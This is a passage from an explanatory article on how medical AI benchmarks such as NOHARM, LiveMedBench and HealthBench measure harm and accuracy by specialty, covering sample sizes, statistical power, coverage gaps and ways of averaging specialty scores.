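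*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* gives a better idea of performance in lung disease than one asthma attack can. Among 50 high-risk responses from each model, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 (8%), Gemini 3.5 Flash 8 (16%) and Grok 4.1 11 (22%). If the responses were independent, the 95% confidence interval for ChatGPT-5.5 would be 3% to 19%. These models are newer and answered different questions, so the difference between 87.5% and 8% doesn't measure how much ChatGPT has improved.

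## NOHARM: how many cases it takes to see severe harm in one specialty

ChatGPT Health's 52% miss rate came from two emergencies, and NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine) also has few cases per specialty. This safety test has 100 base scenarios from real patients, ten in each of ten specialties. The full set is enough to separate the safest AI systems from the most dangerous overall, but ten scenarios per specialty are too few to show in which specialty a system does the most harm.

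The cases are electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary-care doctor asks a specialist about a patient and the specialist answers from the patient's records. The NOHARM team began with 16,399 consultations, of which 4,356 were recent and had a specialist's reply. It chose ten each from allergy, cardiology, dermatology, endocrinology, gastroenterology, haematology, infectious diseases, nephrology, neurology and pulmonology. It looked for detailed, clinically significant cases on varied topics, so the harm rates may not match those for ordinary consultations.

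A revised version came out in July 2026. According to AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026), it adds 1,000 altered versions of the cases to test whether a system's advice stays consistent when the same case is presented differently. AMBOSS sells one of the systems tested.

### Why a missing test counts as an error

The team asked eight language models for good and bad ways to manage each case, then merged duplicates. This left 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a blood test, starting a drug or sending the patient to the emergency department. Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, independently rated how appropriate each action was and how much harm a wrong decision about it could cause. Recommending a harmful action is an error of commission, and leaving out a necessary one is an error of omission.

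Suppose a 60-year-old man has anaemia from a lack of iron. A system recommends iron tablets, a repeat blood count, a test for coeliac disease and a follow-up visit. All four are reasonable, so a grader who checks only what the system wrote would score the advice as 100% accurate. But the system didn't mention an endoscopy, and bowel cancer may be causing the anaemia.

Severity weighting makes such an omission count for more than a minor mistake. The original version of NOHARM gave 1 point for a mild error, 5 for a moderate one and 25 for a severe one, and scored each case as

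safety = 1 − min(25, total points)/25

If the raters graded the missing endoscopy as severe, the case scores 0. An answer with three mild errors scores 0.88, even though it has more errors. The cap at 25 stops one disastrous answer from outweighing several other cases in the average. The weights are a judgement, since nobody can prove that one severe error is as bad as 25 mild ones. When the team changed the weights slightly, the five best systems stayed much the same.

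The July version's main measure is a severity-weighted F1 score. An ordinary F1 score combines precision, the share of recommended actions that are appropriate, with recall, the share of appropriate actions that the system recommends. If the endoscopy is the only omission, precision is 100%, recall is 80% and F1 is 89%, a high score even though the omission could delay a cancer diagnosis. Severity weighting lowers the score because the missing action matters most.

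*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes the same problem with unweighted checklists. Models covered many low-stakes points but often left out urgent ones, such as sending a patient to emergency care. The review recommends that a safety-critical omission cap the whole score. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) instead reports validity and potential harm separately, because an unjustified test can be a bad decision without hurting anyone.

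Several language models do the grading in NOHARM, using the specialists' ratings. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) warns that such judges are better at checking what a clinical note contains than at noticing what it lacks. A fixed list of actions should reduce this problem, because the judge can look for each action in turn. Having doctors set the severity grades also helps, because in a small check in the same study, a clinician agreed that only three of the seven facts AI graders had called critical were critical.

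### From 2.9% to 24.6% of cases

The July version covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, following its advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. LiSA, AMBOSS's own product, had the lowest rate. A baseline that always recommended doing nothing had a rate of 37%. These rates reflect doctors' judgements of what could happen, and no patient received the advice.

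With the 100 base scenarios as the sample, the 95% Wilson intervals are about 1% to 8% for the safest system and 17% to 34% for the most dangerous one, so the gap between them is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, so a system that recommends only high-confidence actions can be unsafe. In the original version, OpenAI's o3 mini was the best at avoiding actions of doubtful value but scored below most other models on safety. Prompting GPT-5 to recommend more made its advice safer, but the same change made Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already recommended more than GPT-5, less safe.

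### Ten cases per specialty

NOHARM's published results break errors down by severity, by omission or commission, and by type of action, but they give no harm rates by specialty. The public repository for ARISE's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, which hosts NOHARM, has none either. In November 2026, Medscape announced in PMLiVE's *Medscape Reports Strong AI Benchmark Results, Details Proprietary ClinVal Framework* that its Clarus model had scored 88.6%, compared with 86.2% for its nearest competitor. Clarus's score also combines all ten specialties.

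A breakdown by specialty would provide little information about any one specialty. If a system made no severe errors in ten neurology cases, the upper 95% limit on its severe-harm rate would still be 26%, higher than the worst system's overall rate. If it made no severe errors in neurology and four in cardiology, a permutation test would give a p-value of 0.09.

Fewer than ten cases per specialty are informative, because most severe errors are omissions and an omission can be severe in only some cases. The do-nothing baseline omits every action and makes severe errors in 37% of cases, so roughly that share of cases can reveal a severe omission. That is three or four cases per specialty on average.

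The grading rule could also create false gaps between specialties. An error counts as severe only if all three raters call it severe; otherwise it gets a lower grade. Suppose each rater independently calls a truly severe error severe 90% of the time in one specialty and 70% of the time in another, where doctors disagree more about treatment. All three would agree on 73% of severe errors in the first specialty but only 34% in the second. The second would appear to have less than half as many severe errors even if the advice were equally bad. The panels also differed, with three specialists in some specialties and two specialists and a general internist in others.

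### Calculating the number of cases

Power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size if that difference exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%, which leaves a one-in-five chance of missing the difference. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends choosing the smallest difference that would matter and calculating the number of cases before the study begins.

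For two specialties with severe-harm rates p₁ and p₂, *Statistical primer* gives the number of independent cases needed in each:

n = [z₁√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p̄ is the average of the two rates. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level, and z₂ is 0.842 for 80% power. To distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 20%:

- The average rate is 0.15, so the first term is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.15 × 0.85) = 0.990.
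- The second term is 0.842 × √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.421.
- The sum is 1.411. Its square, 1.99, divided by 0.1² gives 199 cases in each specialty.

With ten cases in each specialty, a permutation test would detect this difference only about 1% of the time. The number of cases needed rises quickly as harm becomes rarer:

| Severe-harm rates to tell apart | Cases needed in each specialty |
|---|---|
| 10% and 50% | 20 |
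| 10% and 30% | 62 |
| 10% and 20% | 199 |
| 5% and 10% | 435 |
| 2.9% and 5.8% | 776 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,319 |

Each of the last four rows compares a rate with one twice as high. A safer system therefore needs a larger test to show where it is weakest. Surgeons face the same problem with rare complications. *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* calculates that a trial comparing repeat surgery rates of 5% and 10% needs 433 patients per group, almost the same as the table's figure.

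These numbers are for one comparison chosen in advance. Comparing every pair of ten specialties takes 45 comparisons. With a Bonferroni correction for all 45, distinguishing a 10% rate of severe harm from a 20% rate requires about 430 cases per specialty instead of 199.

The main obstacle is the doctors' time. NOHARM needed 12,747 ratings for 100 cases, or about 127 per case. At that rate, 200 cases in each of ten specialties would need about 255,000 ratings.

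Too little data per group is a common problem in medical AI. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of models that predict patients' risks, estimates a 73% chance of detecting a true five-point gap with 8,000 patients per group. All 78 of its subgroups were smaller, with a median of 308 patients.

### What rewordings add

NOHARM has 110 versions of cases per specialty if one counts the altered ones, which seems much closer to 199. But a system will often make the same error on several versions of a case, as ChatGPT Health did with the asthma attack. The effective sample size therefore depends on ρ, the correlation between responses to the same case:

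| ρ | Effective sample size of 10 cases with 11 versions each | Limit with unlimited versions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 37 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 12.5 |

Adding rewordings cannot raise the effective sample size above the number of base scenarios divided by ρ. With ten scenarios, rewordings alone could reach an effective sample size of 200 only if ρ were 0.05 or lower, in which case a system's result on one version would barely help predict its result on another. A set of 110 different cases would have an effective sample size of 110 whatever ρ was.

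Tests outside medicine suggest that ρ is often high. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured repeated runs on programming problems and found that the variation between runs was 0.28 times the variation between problems, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.78. Rewordings probably change answers more often than plain repeats, so their ρ should be somewhat lower.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compares ways of allocating a fixed number of model calls on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan that added new questions first. Differences between questions in the same category accounted for 72% of the variance in the estimated score, compared with 8% for differences between categories. If the same holds for medical cases, a specialty's score will depend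 much more on which cases are chosen than on the specialty itself.

However, rewordings are cheap. ARISE estimates that a full run of the benchmark with a large model costs $125 to $400, while each new case takes about 127 ratings by doctors. In the programming tests, repeats became worthwhile once a new problem cost more than about 3.5 times as much as a model response, and a new NOHARM case must cost far more than that. Rewordings are therefore worth running to test whether the same patient would get the same advice from a differently worded message, but they cannot show how a system would handle other patients in that specialty.

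### Choosing cases that give more information

Oversampling means giving small specialties a larger share of the test cases than they have in real use. It helps because the smaller group limits the precision of a comparison. Comparing 50 allergy cases with 1,000 cardiology cases is about as precise as comparing 95 cases from each. Replacing 100 of the cardiology cases with allergy cases raises the equivalent number to 257 from each without making the test larger. To estimate the overall harm rate, the researcher then has to weight each specialty's harm rate by its share of real use.

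*Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing whether language models treat groups fairly, enlarged one test from 30 pairs of items to 50 after a power calculation. Even 50 pairs were enough to detect only strong differences. The analysis program labels any group with fewer than 25 pairs "insufficient sample" and gives an interval but no significance test. Because this rule is built into the program, a researcher can't drop it after seeing an interesting result.

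Targeted sampling concentrates on high-stakes cases, in which serious failures are possible. Suppose all severe harm occurs in these cases, and they make up 37% of cases in both specialties. Overall severe harm rates of 10% and 20% then correspond to 27% and 54% among the high-stakes cases. Telling those rates apart takes about 51 high-stakes cases per specialty, instead of 199 ordinary ones. The high-stakes cases would have to be identified before the full rating, perhaps by having one specialist in each specialty screen about 140 consultations. The test would also miss severe errors of commission in cases that looked harmless, such as recommending a dangerous drug for a minor rash.

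Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* uses this approach to test whether models flag patients who need prompt attention. Of its 900 synthetic patients, 640 are serious cases and 260 are benign. A model that missed 10% of the serious cases would make 64 dangerous errors, affecting 7.1% of the patients in the test. In a clinic where 5% of patients had serious conditions, the same model would miss a serious condition in 0.5% of all patients. A clinic therefore has to adjust the results of a targeted test to its own mix of patients.

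A program can also use the results so far to choose what to test next. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) describes a method that repeatedly tests prompts with uncertain results. When it had collected as many responses as there were prompts, it had tried only 26% of the prompts in JailbreakBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, and 67% of those in GAIA, a test of general assistants. In a medical test, such a method could leave a small specialty almost untested unless the designer required a minimum number of cases from each specialty.

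### Setting a limit instead of comparing

A neurology clinic can set a maximum severe-harm rate, much like the minimum accuracy in the French exam example, and may not need to know whether a system is safer in neurology than in cardiology. If the maximum is 10%, a system passes if it makes no severe errors in 29 independent cases, or at most two in 61, because the upper 95% confidence limit on its severe-harm rate is then below 10%.

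The larger test is less likely to fail a good system. A system with a true severe-harm rate of 2.9% would pass the 29-case test only 43% of the time, because one severe error is enough to fail. It would pass the 61-case test 74% of the time. Running the larger test in all ten specialties would take 610 cases and about 78,000 ratings, less than a third of the 255,000 ratings needed for 200 cases in each specialty.

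## LiveMedBench: specialties that tests hardly cover

*LiveMedBench*, released in February 2026, has 2,756 cases from online medical communities. Because the cases depend on what people happen to post, its 38 specialties differ greatly in size, whereas NOHARM's designers chose ten cases for each of ten specialties. Some of LiveMedBench's specialties have poor coverage, meaning few questions, or only certain kinds of question, compared with the specialty's share of real use.

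### How forum posts became test cases

The cases come from two Chinese websites, DXY and MedLive, and two English-language ones, iCliniq and the Student Doctor Network. A language model extracted the patient's account, the question and the doctor's advice from each thread. It then turned the advice into a rubric, with about six points per case, which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used to grade answers.

Gastroenterology and hepatology has 375 cases, urology 210 and psychiatry 205. That leaves 1,966 cases for the other 35 specialties, or 56 each on average. The developers say this spread of cases reflects how common the problems are, but they don't compare the case counts with clinic visits. It would be surprising for urology to rank second in most clinics. It may rank so high here because some people would rather ask a website than a doctor about urinary and sexual problems.

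LiveMedBench excludes posts that needed an image and keeps only those that a verified physician had answered. Both filters make answers easier to grade, but they remove more posts from some specialties than from others. Suppose 200 people post about skin problems and 200 about urinary ones, and 60% of the skin posts rely on a photograph, compared with 10% of the urinary posts. The image filter would leave 80 dermatology cases and 180 urology cases. The dermatology score would also cover only skin posts without photographs. If a model would score 80% on those posts and 50% on the ones with photographs, its dermatology score would be 80%, but its score across all skin posts would be 62%.

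Requiring a physician's answer excludes unanswered posts, and the effect of this is harder to see. A post may go unanswered because it is vague, because the condition is rare, or because few specialists in that field use the site. People with such questions may be especially likely to turn to a chatbot.

Another check listed the facts needed to answer each question safely, such as when a headache began and how bad it is, and calculated what share of them the post contained. This favours complete accounts, although real patients often leave things out. Only 4.5% of the cases focus on whether a model asks for missing information. Another 3.3% focus on whether it recognises an emergency, which is about 91 cases, or between two and three per specialty.

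### Reading the scores by specialty

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best of the 38 models, with 39.2% of the available points. The best model from another company, xAI's Grok 4.1, earned 28.3%. Much stronger models have since come out. The developers planned to add cases to *LiveMedBench* every week, but its project page still listed 2,756 in April 2026.

Models generally did better in gastroenterology and emergency medicine, and worse in dentistry, paediatric surgery and allergy. The developers suggest that models have seen less text about the weaker fields, but their error analysis gives this little support. They used GPT-4.1 to identify the cause of failure in each of six models' 100 lowest-scoring cases. GPT-4.1 attributed 8 of GPT-5.2's failures to missing or outdated knowledge, 35 to ignoring details about the patient and 28 to applying guidelines too rigidly. However, those 100 cases come from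 all specialties together, so missing knowledge could still be the main problem in a small specialty such as dentistry.

The developers show the specialty scores as a heatmap and don't report a test of the differences. As in the French exam, scores for specialties with few cases are noisy, and the grading adds uncertainty. Two physicians scored answers to 50 cases, and the correlation between their average scores and those of the grader, GPT-4.1, was 0.54 with a rubric (95% interval about 0.31 to 0.71) and 0.26 without one. Even with the rubric, the grading could contain substantial error. Fifty cases are also little more than one per specialty, too few to show whether GPT-4.1 grades some specialties more strictly than others.

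The developers also correlated the models' scores across specialties. Scores in cardiology, haematology, infectious disease and lung medicine had correlations above 0.9 with one another, but pathology's correlations were lower. The developers concluded that general diagnostic skill doesn't automatically carry over to pathology. Noise in the pathology scores could also explain the lower correlations. If half the variance in a specialty's scores is noise, its correlation with a precisely measured specialty will be about √0.5, or 0.71, even if the models' true scores in the two are perfectly correlated.

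The developers compared each model's 100 worst cases to argue that the cases themselves were sound. The average Jaccard similarity, which is the number of cases on both lists divided by the number on at least one, was 0.24. They considered this low, but it means that two models typically shared about 39 of their 100 worst cases, while two random lists would share about four. Some cases are probably hard for every model or have a faulty rubric. In a specialty with 20 cases, a handful of these would lower every model's score.

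On LiveMedBench, 32 of the 38 models scored lower on cases posted after their training data ended. The developers attribute this to outdated knowledge and to models having seen older cases during training. Scores would also fall if more of the newer cases came from harder specialties. Comparing old and new cases within each specialty would help to tell these explanations apart.

### A failure that barely moves the total

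Imagine a test in which 98% of the questions come from common specialties and 2% from a rare one. A model gets 90% right in the common specialties and 50% in the rare one. Its total score is

0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 50% = 89.2%

Raising the score in the rare specialty to 90% would lift the total to 90.0%. If the model got every question in that specialty wrong, the total would be 88.2%. With 2,756 questions, the 95% interval around a total of 89.2% extends about 1.2 points either way, so even a drop to 88.2% could be due to chance.

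A developer who wants a higher total also has little reason to fix the problem. Improving the common specialties by one point adds 0.98 points to the total, while raising the rare specialty from 50% to 90% adds only 0.8.

### Four ways of averaging

An evaluator can combine specialty scores in several ways, and the choice can decide which model comes out ahead. These are invented results for two models on 1,000 questions:

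| | Questions | Share of a hospital's use | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal medicine | 700 | 60% | 92% | 88% |
| Cardiology | 280 | 30% | 90% | 85% |
| Allergy | 20 | 10% | 55% | 80% |
| **Average over questions** | | | 90.7% | 87.0% |
| **Average over specialties** | | | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| **Weighted by use** | | | 87.7% | 86.3% |
| **Worst specialty** | | | 55% | 80% |

Averaging over questions gives a precise figure, but it weights each specialty by how many questions the test's makers included. Allergy counts for 2% here only because the test has 20 allergy questions.

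Averaging over specialties gives allergy the same weight as internal medicine, so model A's failure becomes visible. But each allergy question then counts 35 times as much as one in internal medicine, and model A's standard error rises from 0.9 points to 3.8. The result also depends on how specialties are labeled. If the evaluator split internal medicine into five specialties, and each model was equally accurate on all five, allergy's weight would fall from a third to a seventh and the two models would tie at 86.4%.

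Weighting scores by real use suits a hospital that has records of what its staff ask. Without such records, an evaluator has to guess the weights. Weighting by use can also hide failures on rare but important questions. For example, a model could fail most questions about meningitis and still score well. Past performance can also affect use, because doctors who got poor answers about allergy may have stopped asking about it.

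Reporting the worst specialty's score clearly shows model A's failure, but the result then depends on one small group, and the worst of many small groups can score low by chance alone, as with the Penn State ratings. An evaluator could also raise the reported score by relabelling specialties. For example, merging allergy into internal medicine would raise model A's worst score from 55% to 90%.

An evaluator who publishes the score and the number of questions for every specialty lets readers calculate whichever average they need.

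### Weak groups inside a single label

An average can hide poor results for one group. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had already described this problem in medical imaging, calling it hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020). Images with the same label can belong to different subgroups, and a program can do well on the label as a whole while failing on one subgroup.

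One example was a program that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube to drain the air, and many of the X-rays showed patients who already had a tube. Its performance was measured by AUC, the probability that the program ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a tube and 0.77 for those without. So the program did worse on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

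Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described three ways to find such subgroups. Experts can list them in advance and label the cases, reviewers can look for a common feature among the errors, or a program can group similar cases into clusters and compare their error rates. The last two methods cannot reveal a subgroup that the test lacks entirely, so an evaluator worried about coverage needs the experts' list.

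### What HealthBench and its successors contain

Such subgroups also exist in tests of language models. *ClinConsensus* (2026) introduces a Chinese test with 2,500 cases and 75,000 criteria. It reports that OpenAI's HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 rubric criteria from 262 physicians. Extra criteria make the grading of each case more detailed, but they don't improve the coverage of any specialty. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* says HealthBench covers 26 specialties, though that number probably describes the physicians and not the questions.

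A team at Apple examined the questions themselves. Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, used GPT-5.2 to label 18,707 consumer queries from six public tests. HealthBench supplied 3,692 of them, including these:

| Topic in HealthBench | Queries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| General infections | 425 | 11.5% |
| Brain and nerves | 344 | 9.3% |
| Digestion and nutrition | 339 | 9.2% |
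| Skin and hair | 315 | 8.5% |
| Mental health | 261 | 7.1% |
| Heart and circulation | 245 | 6.6% |
| Kidney and urinary | 88 | 2.4% |
| Cancer | 85 | 2.3% |
| Eyes and vision | 65 | 1.8% |

Of the 261 mental health queries, 79 are about mental health after childbirth, 47 are about depression and only 12 are about suicidal thoughts. If a model dropped from full marks to zero on those 12, its average over all 3,692 queries would fall by 0.3 points.

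Also dividing the queries by length makes the groups smaller. The median HealthBench query has 16 words, and Rajkomar and colleagues classed 12.3% as detailed. If that share also holds for eye problems, only about eight of the 65 eye queries are detailed, which is too few to compare long and short questions.

Newer tests for clinicians' work are smaller. HealthBench Professional has 525 cases, and PhysicianBench, which tests whether models can carry out tasks in electronic health records, has 100 cases across 21 specialties, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). That averages fewer than five cases per specialty, half as many as NOHARM. OpenAI chose the HealthBench Professional cases from 15,079 candidates and raised the share of difficult ones about 3.5-fold, so the test, like other targeted tests, doesn't estimate how a model would do on a typical day's queries.

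### Missing patients and conditions

Rajkomar and colleagues compared the purpose of the queries in all six tests with the reasons people visit doctors' offices in the United States:

| Purpose | Share of test queries | Share of office visits |
|---|---|---|
| Managing a chronic condition | 5.5% | 39% |
| Prevention | 2.7% | 23% |
| New symptoms | 24.2% | 24% |

More than a sixth of the queries are about sleep and fitness data. These 3,271 prompts came from only 857 cases. Without them, chronic conditions still account for only 6.7% of the queries. But office visits are an imperfect guide to what people ask chatbots. Someone with stable diabetes may see a doctor every few months and rarely have a question in between. Records of real chatbot conversations would be a better standard.

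Only 4.6% of the queries explicitly involve someone over 65, although this age group sees doctors more than three times as often as adults under 45. The real gap may be smaller, because 89% of the queries involve adults whose age group isn't clear from the text, and some of them may be over 65.

Of the 73 queries that mention suicidal thoughts, 62 come from a collection of single forum posts, so they can test a model's first reply but not how it handles a conversation in which someone becomes more distressed.

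The mismatch with disease burden is larger. Malaria and tuberculosis together kill more than 1.8 million people a year, but only 39 of the 18,707 queries mention malaria and 25 mention tuberculosis, compared with 365 for Covid-19. LiveMedBench uses most of HealthBench's themes but leaves out global health because such cases were less common on its source websites. A high average on these tests is almost no evidence of how well a model would advise a parent whose child has a fever in a region with malaria.

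Weighting a test by deaths would almost remove skin conditions, which rarely kill but which people often ask about. A test designer has to decide whether the score should reflect how often people ask about a condition, how much harm a bad answer could do, or both.

Rajkomar and colleagues didn't test whether models do worse on the missing kinds of query. When tests hardly cover an area, nobody knows how well models perform there, so a hospital should not read thin coverage as evidence that a model is weak in that area.

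Measured coverage also depends on how queries are labeled by specialty. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the same specialty for 80.6% of the HealthBench queries. A few labeling mistakes in a large specialty can badly distort a small one. If a program mislabels 1% of 1,000 internal medicine queries as allergy, and the test has 20 real allergy queries, a third of the queries in the allergy group will be about internal medicine.

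### Which specialties researchers study

Coverage can also be measured by counting published studies instead of queries. *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (Bedi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 519 studies. Surgery accounted for 11.4% of them and ophthalmology for 6.9%, while nuclear medicine accounted for 0.6%, physical medicine for 0.4% and medical genetics for 0.2% (one study).

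An early version of the review classified 42% of studies as internal medicine. The published version splits these into internal medicine (16.4%) and general health care applications (25.6%), so more than half of them belonged to no particular specialty.

A later review, *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026), found a similar imbalance among 247 studies from a search in January 2025. It assigned 57 studies to internal medicine, 40 to surgery and 35 to radiology, but only seven to psychiatry, six to dermatology and three to general practice, although many patients take a new problem to a general practitioner first. Neurology doesn't appear because it was not among the 19 specialties available to the review's labelling program.

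Reviews also differ on which specialties get the most attention. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* covers studies in which people judged the models' answers. Radiology had the most studies, with 12, followed by urology with nine and general surgery with eight. Internal medicine was not among the eight specialties with more than five studies. The review's choice of studies and its use of the American specialty boards' categories could both explain the different order.

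The number of studies is only a rough measure of coverage. Ten studies with 20 questions each contribute fewer questions than one study with 500, and several studies may reuse the same exam. To measure coverage in dermatology, for example, a reviewer would need to count the distinct cases and record how many included a photograph, how long the questions were and how urgent the problems were.

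## Do the same specialties come out weak in every study?

The weakest specialties mostly differ from study to study. Dermatology and neurology had low validity ratings in the Penn State study, but OpenAI's o3 scored well above its average in both on the French exam. Psychiatry was one of o3's worst subjects on that exam, but it was another model's best field on Peru's exams for doctors seeking specialist training.

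At Stanford, specialists write templates that list what a primary-care doctor should include when asking them for advice about a condition. In *Asking the Right Questions*, McCoy, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave six models only the specialty and the name of the condition, and asked them to write the template. A grading model then checked how many of the specialists' items each model's template included. Coverage was 97.4% in nephrology and 61.5% in psychiatry.

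The 125 test templates covered 20 specialties, or about six each. If psychiatry had six templates of eight items, and the items were independent, the 95% interval for its score would be 47% to 74%, so noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The models also tended to write long lists, which makes high coverage easier. When the team cut each list to the same length as the specialists' list, coverage fell to about 70% in the best specialties and below 45% in psychiatry.

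*PeruMedQA* (Carrillo-Larco, Lovón Melgarejo and colleagues, 2025) tested ten medical models on 8,380 Peruvian exam questions. The best model, medgemma-27b, scored 89.3% in psychiatry, 77.3% in neurosurgery and 76.1% in radiology. Surgical fields had the most questions that no model got right, with 12.6% in both ophthalmology and general surgery.

That 12.6% must be ophthalmology's share of the 190 questions that every model got wrong, or 24 questions, rather than its failure rate. The team gives a matching figure of 21% for 2025, and 21% of that year's 1,400 questions would be about 295, which is more than the 190 missed across all years. If ophthalmology had 700 questions, as psychiatry apparently did, every model failed on 3.4% of them, compared with 2.3% across all the exams. Surgical fields may be somewhat harder, but by much less than the published figures suggest.

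*Medical reasoning in LLMs* reports a third, smaller test. DeepSeek-R1 made seven errors on 100 questions from 30 specialties, and the errors did not cluster in any specialty.

### Four specialties across eight tests

The tests differ in difficulty and scoring, so the last column gives a comparison from within the same test.

| Specialty | Task | Model | Base cases | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
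| Dermatology | Everyday questions, rated by physicians | Four, mostly Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 or more | Median validity 3 of 5 | 4 in most specialties |
| | French exam | o3 | 125 | 83.2% | 73.2% overall |
| | Choosing how urgently to seek care | ChatGPT Health | 1 | 96.9% | 66.2% overall |
| Internal medicine | Everyday questions | Four, mostly Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 or more | Median validity 3 | 4 in most specialties |
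| | Medscape cases | o1 | 766 | 93.6% | 94.3% overall |
| | MOOVE ratings | Several | 46 or more | Mean harmlessness 1.15 | 6th best of 15 |
| Neurology | Everyday questions | Four, mostly Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 or more | Median validity 3 | 4 in most specialties |
| | French exam | o3 | 177 | 80.8% | 73.2% overall |
| | MOOVE ratings | Several | 94 or more | Mean harmlessness 1.13 | 8th best of 15 |
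| | 100 mixed questions | DeepSeek-R1 | 12 | 100% | 93% overall |
| Psychiatry | Everyday questions | Four, mostly Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 or more | Median information quality 3 | Among the four lowest |
| | French exam | o3 | 142 | 59.9% | 73.2% overall |
| | Medscape cases | GPT-4o | 75 | 84.0% | 88.4% overall |
| | Medscape cases | o1 | 75 | 97.3% | 94.3% overall |
| | MOOVE ratings | Several | 9 or more | Mean harmlessness 1.32 | 4th best of 15 |
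| | Consultation templates | Six | About 6 | 61.5% | 97.4% in nephrology |
| | Peruvian exams | medgemma-27b | 700 | 89.3% | 76.1% in radiology |

Dermatology, internal medicine and neurology look weak only in the Penn State ratings, where chance alone could have produced the low validity medians. The French results are much stronger evidence, and dermatology and neurology don't look weak in them. ChatGPT Health's 96.9% adds almost no evidence, because all 32 responses were to one scenario.

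Psychiatry's ranking does seem to vary between tests. The French exam has 142 psychiatry questions and the Peruvian exams apparently have 700, so noise can't explain why psychiatry is near the bottom of one and at the top of the other. The two tests used different models and questions, and the French test kept only questions that three small models had got wrong.

The choice of model can also change a specialty's position, so a hospital that has checked one model could draw the wrong conclusion about another. On the same 75 Medscape questions, psychiatry was GPT-4o's lowest group and o1's highest, a difference of ten right answers. On the French psychiatry questions, Qwen2.5-72B scored 17 points below its average, while Llama-3-70B-UltraMedical scored only one point below.

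### Pathology and paediatrics

The evidence of weakness across studies is stronger for pathology than for any of those four. On MOOVE, pathology had the second-highest published rate of dangerous answers, after ECG reading. On the French questions with several right options, Bazoge lists pathological anatomy among the hardest subjects, with scores below 40%, while the best model averaged 55% over all subjects.

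*The performance of ChatGPT and other large language models on multiple‐choice questions* (Cheverko, Mavrych and colleagues, 2026) combined 41 studies of questions in the basic medical sciences. OpenAI's models from GPT-4 to o1 averaged 75% in pathology and 83% to 87% in most other disciplines (p = 0.04). But pathology had the lowest score of the seven groups compared, and multiplying the p-value by seven to correct for singling out the lowest gives 0.28.

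A different mix of models could also have produced much of that gap. GPT-4 averaged 82% over all disciplines and the later models averaged 90%, but the comparison by discipline combined them. If the pathology studies had mostly used GPT-4, pathology would look several points worse for that reason alone. At least one model, medgemma-27b, did well in pathology, scoring 92% on Peru's 2024 exam, although the team singled out that year as one of its best.

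Models have repeatedly had a smaller lead over doctors in paediatrics. *Artificial Intelligence Outperforms Physicians in General Medical Knowledge* (Miranda, Pereira-Silva and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4-turbo with 17,144 physicians from four European countries on 600 exam questions. The model did better than the physicians except in paediatrics. Paediatrics was also the only Medscape group in which o1 had no lead over the clinicians' vote.

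The European result gives a reason to single out paediatrics before looking at the Medscape data, so the p-value of 0.017 for the direct comparison with internal medicine deserves more weight. However, a smaller lead doesn't mean the models are bad at paediatrics. o3 got 69.8% of the French paediatric questions right, and its overall average falls within the 95% interval of 63% to 76%.

### What the pooled studies can show

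A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies. To find out whether specialty matters, researchers can use meta-regression, which predicts each study's accuracy from features such as its specialty and type of task. A moderator is a feature that changes the expected result.

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025) pooled 83 studies published up to June 2024. The models' average diagnostic accuracy was 52.1% (95% interval 47.0% to 57.1%). Only urology and dermatology differed significantly from general medicine (p < 0.001 for both). Accuracy in dermatology was higher than in general medicine.

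The urology result comes from a single study of GPT-3.5 on 306 cases. That study had its own patients, prompts and scoring, and a regression cannot separate their effects from the effect of urology. Eight other specialties also had only one study each. Dermatology had four studies, with 207 cases between them, and the team rated all four at high risk of bias, as it did 76% of the studies overall.

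The non-significant results are also weak evidence that specialties are alike. Judging by the interval around the average, single studies typically differed from it by roughly 23 points. Neurology had four studies and general medicine had 27, so their averages would need to differ by about 25 points to reach significance, and a 15-point weakness in neurology could easily go undetected.

Strasser and colleagues gave every model the same Swiss exam questions, which avoided differences between studies. They found no significant differences between specialties after correcting for multiple tests. But 72 questions were in general medicine, which included neurology and dermatology, and the other four groups had between 8 and 13 each. If a model got 6 of the 8 gynaecology questions right, the 95% interval for its accuracy would be 41% to 93%.

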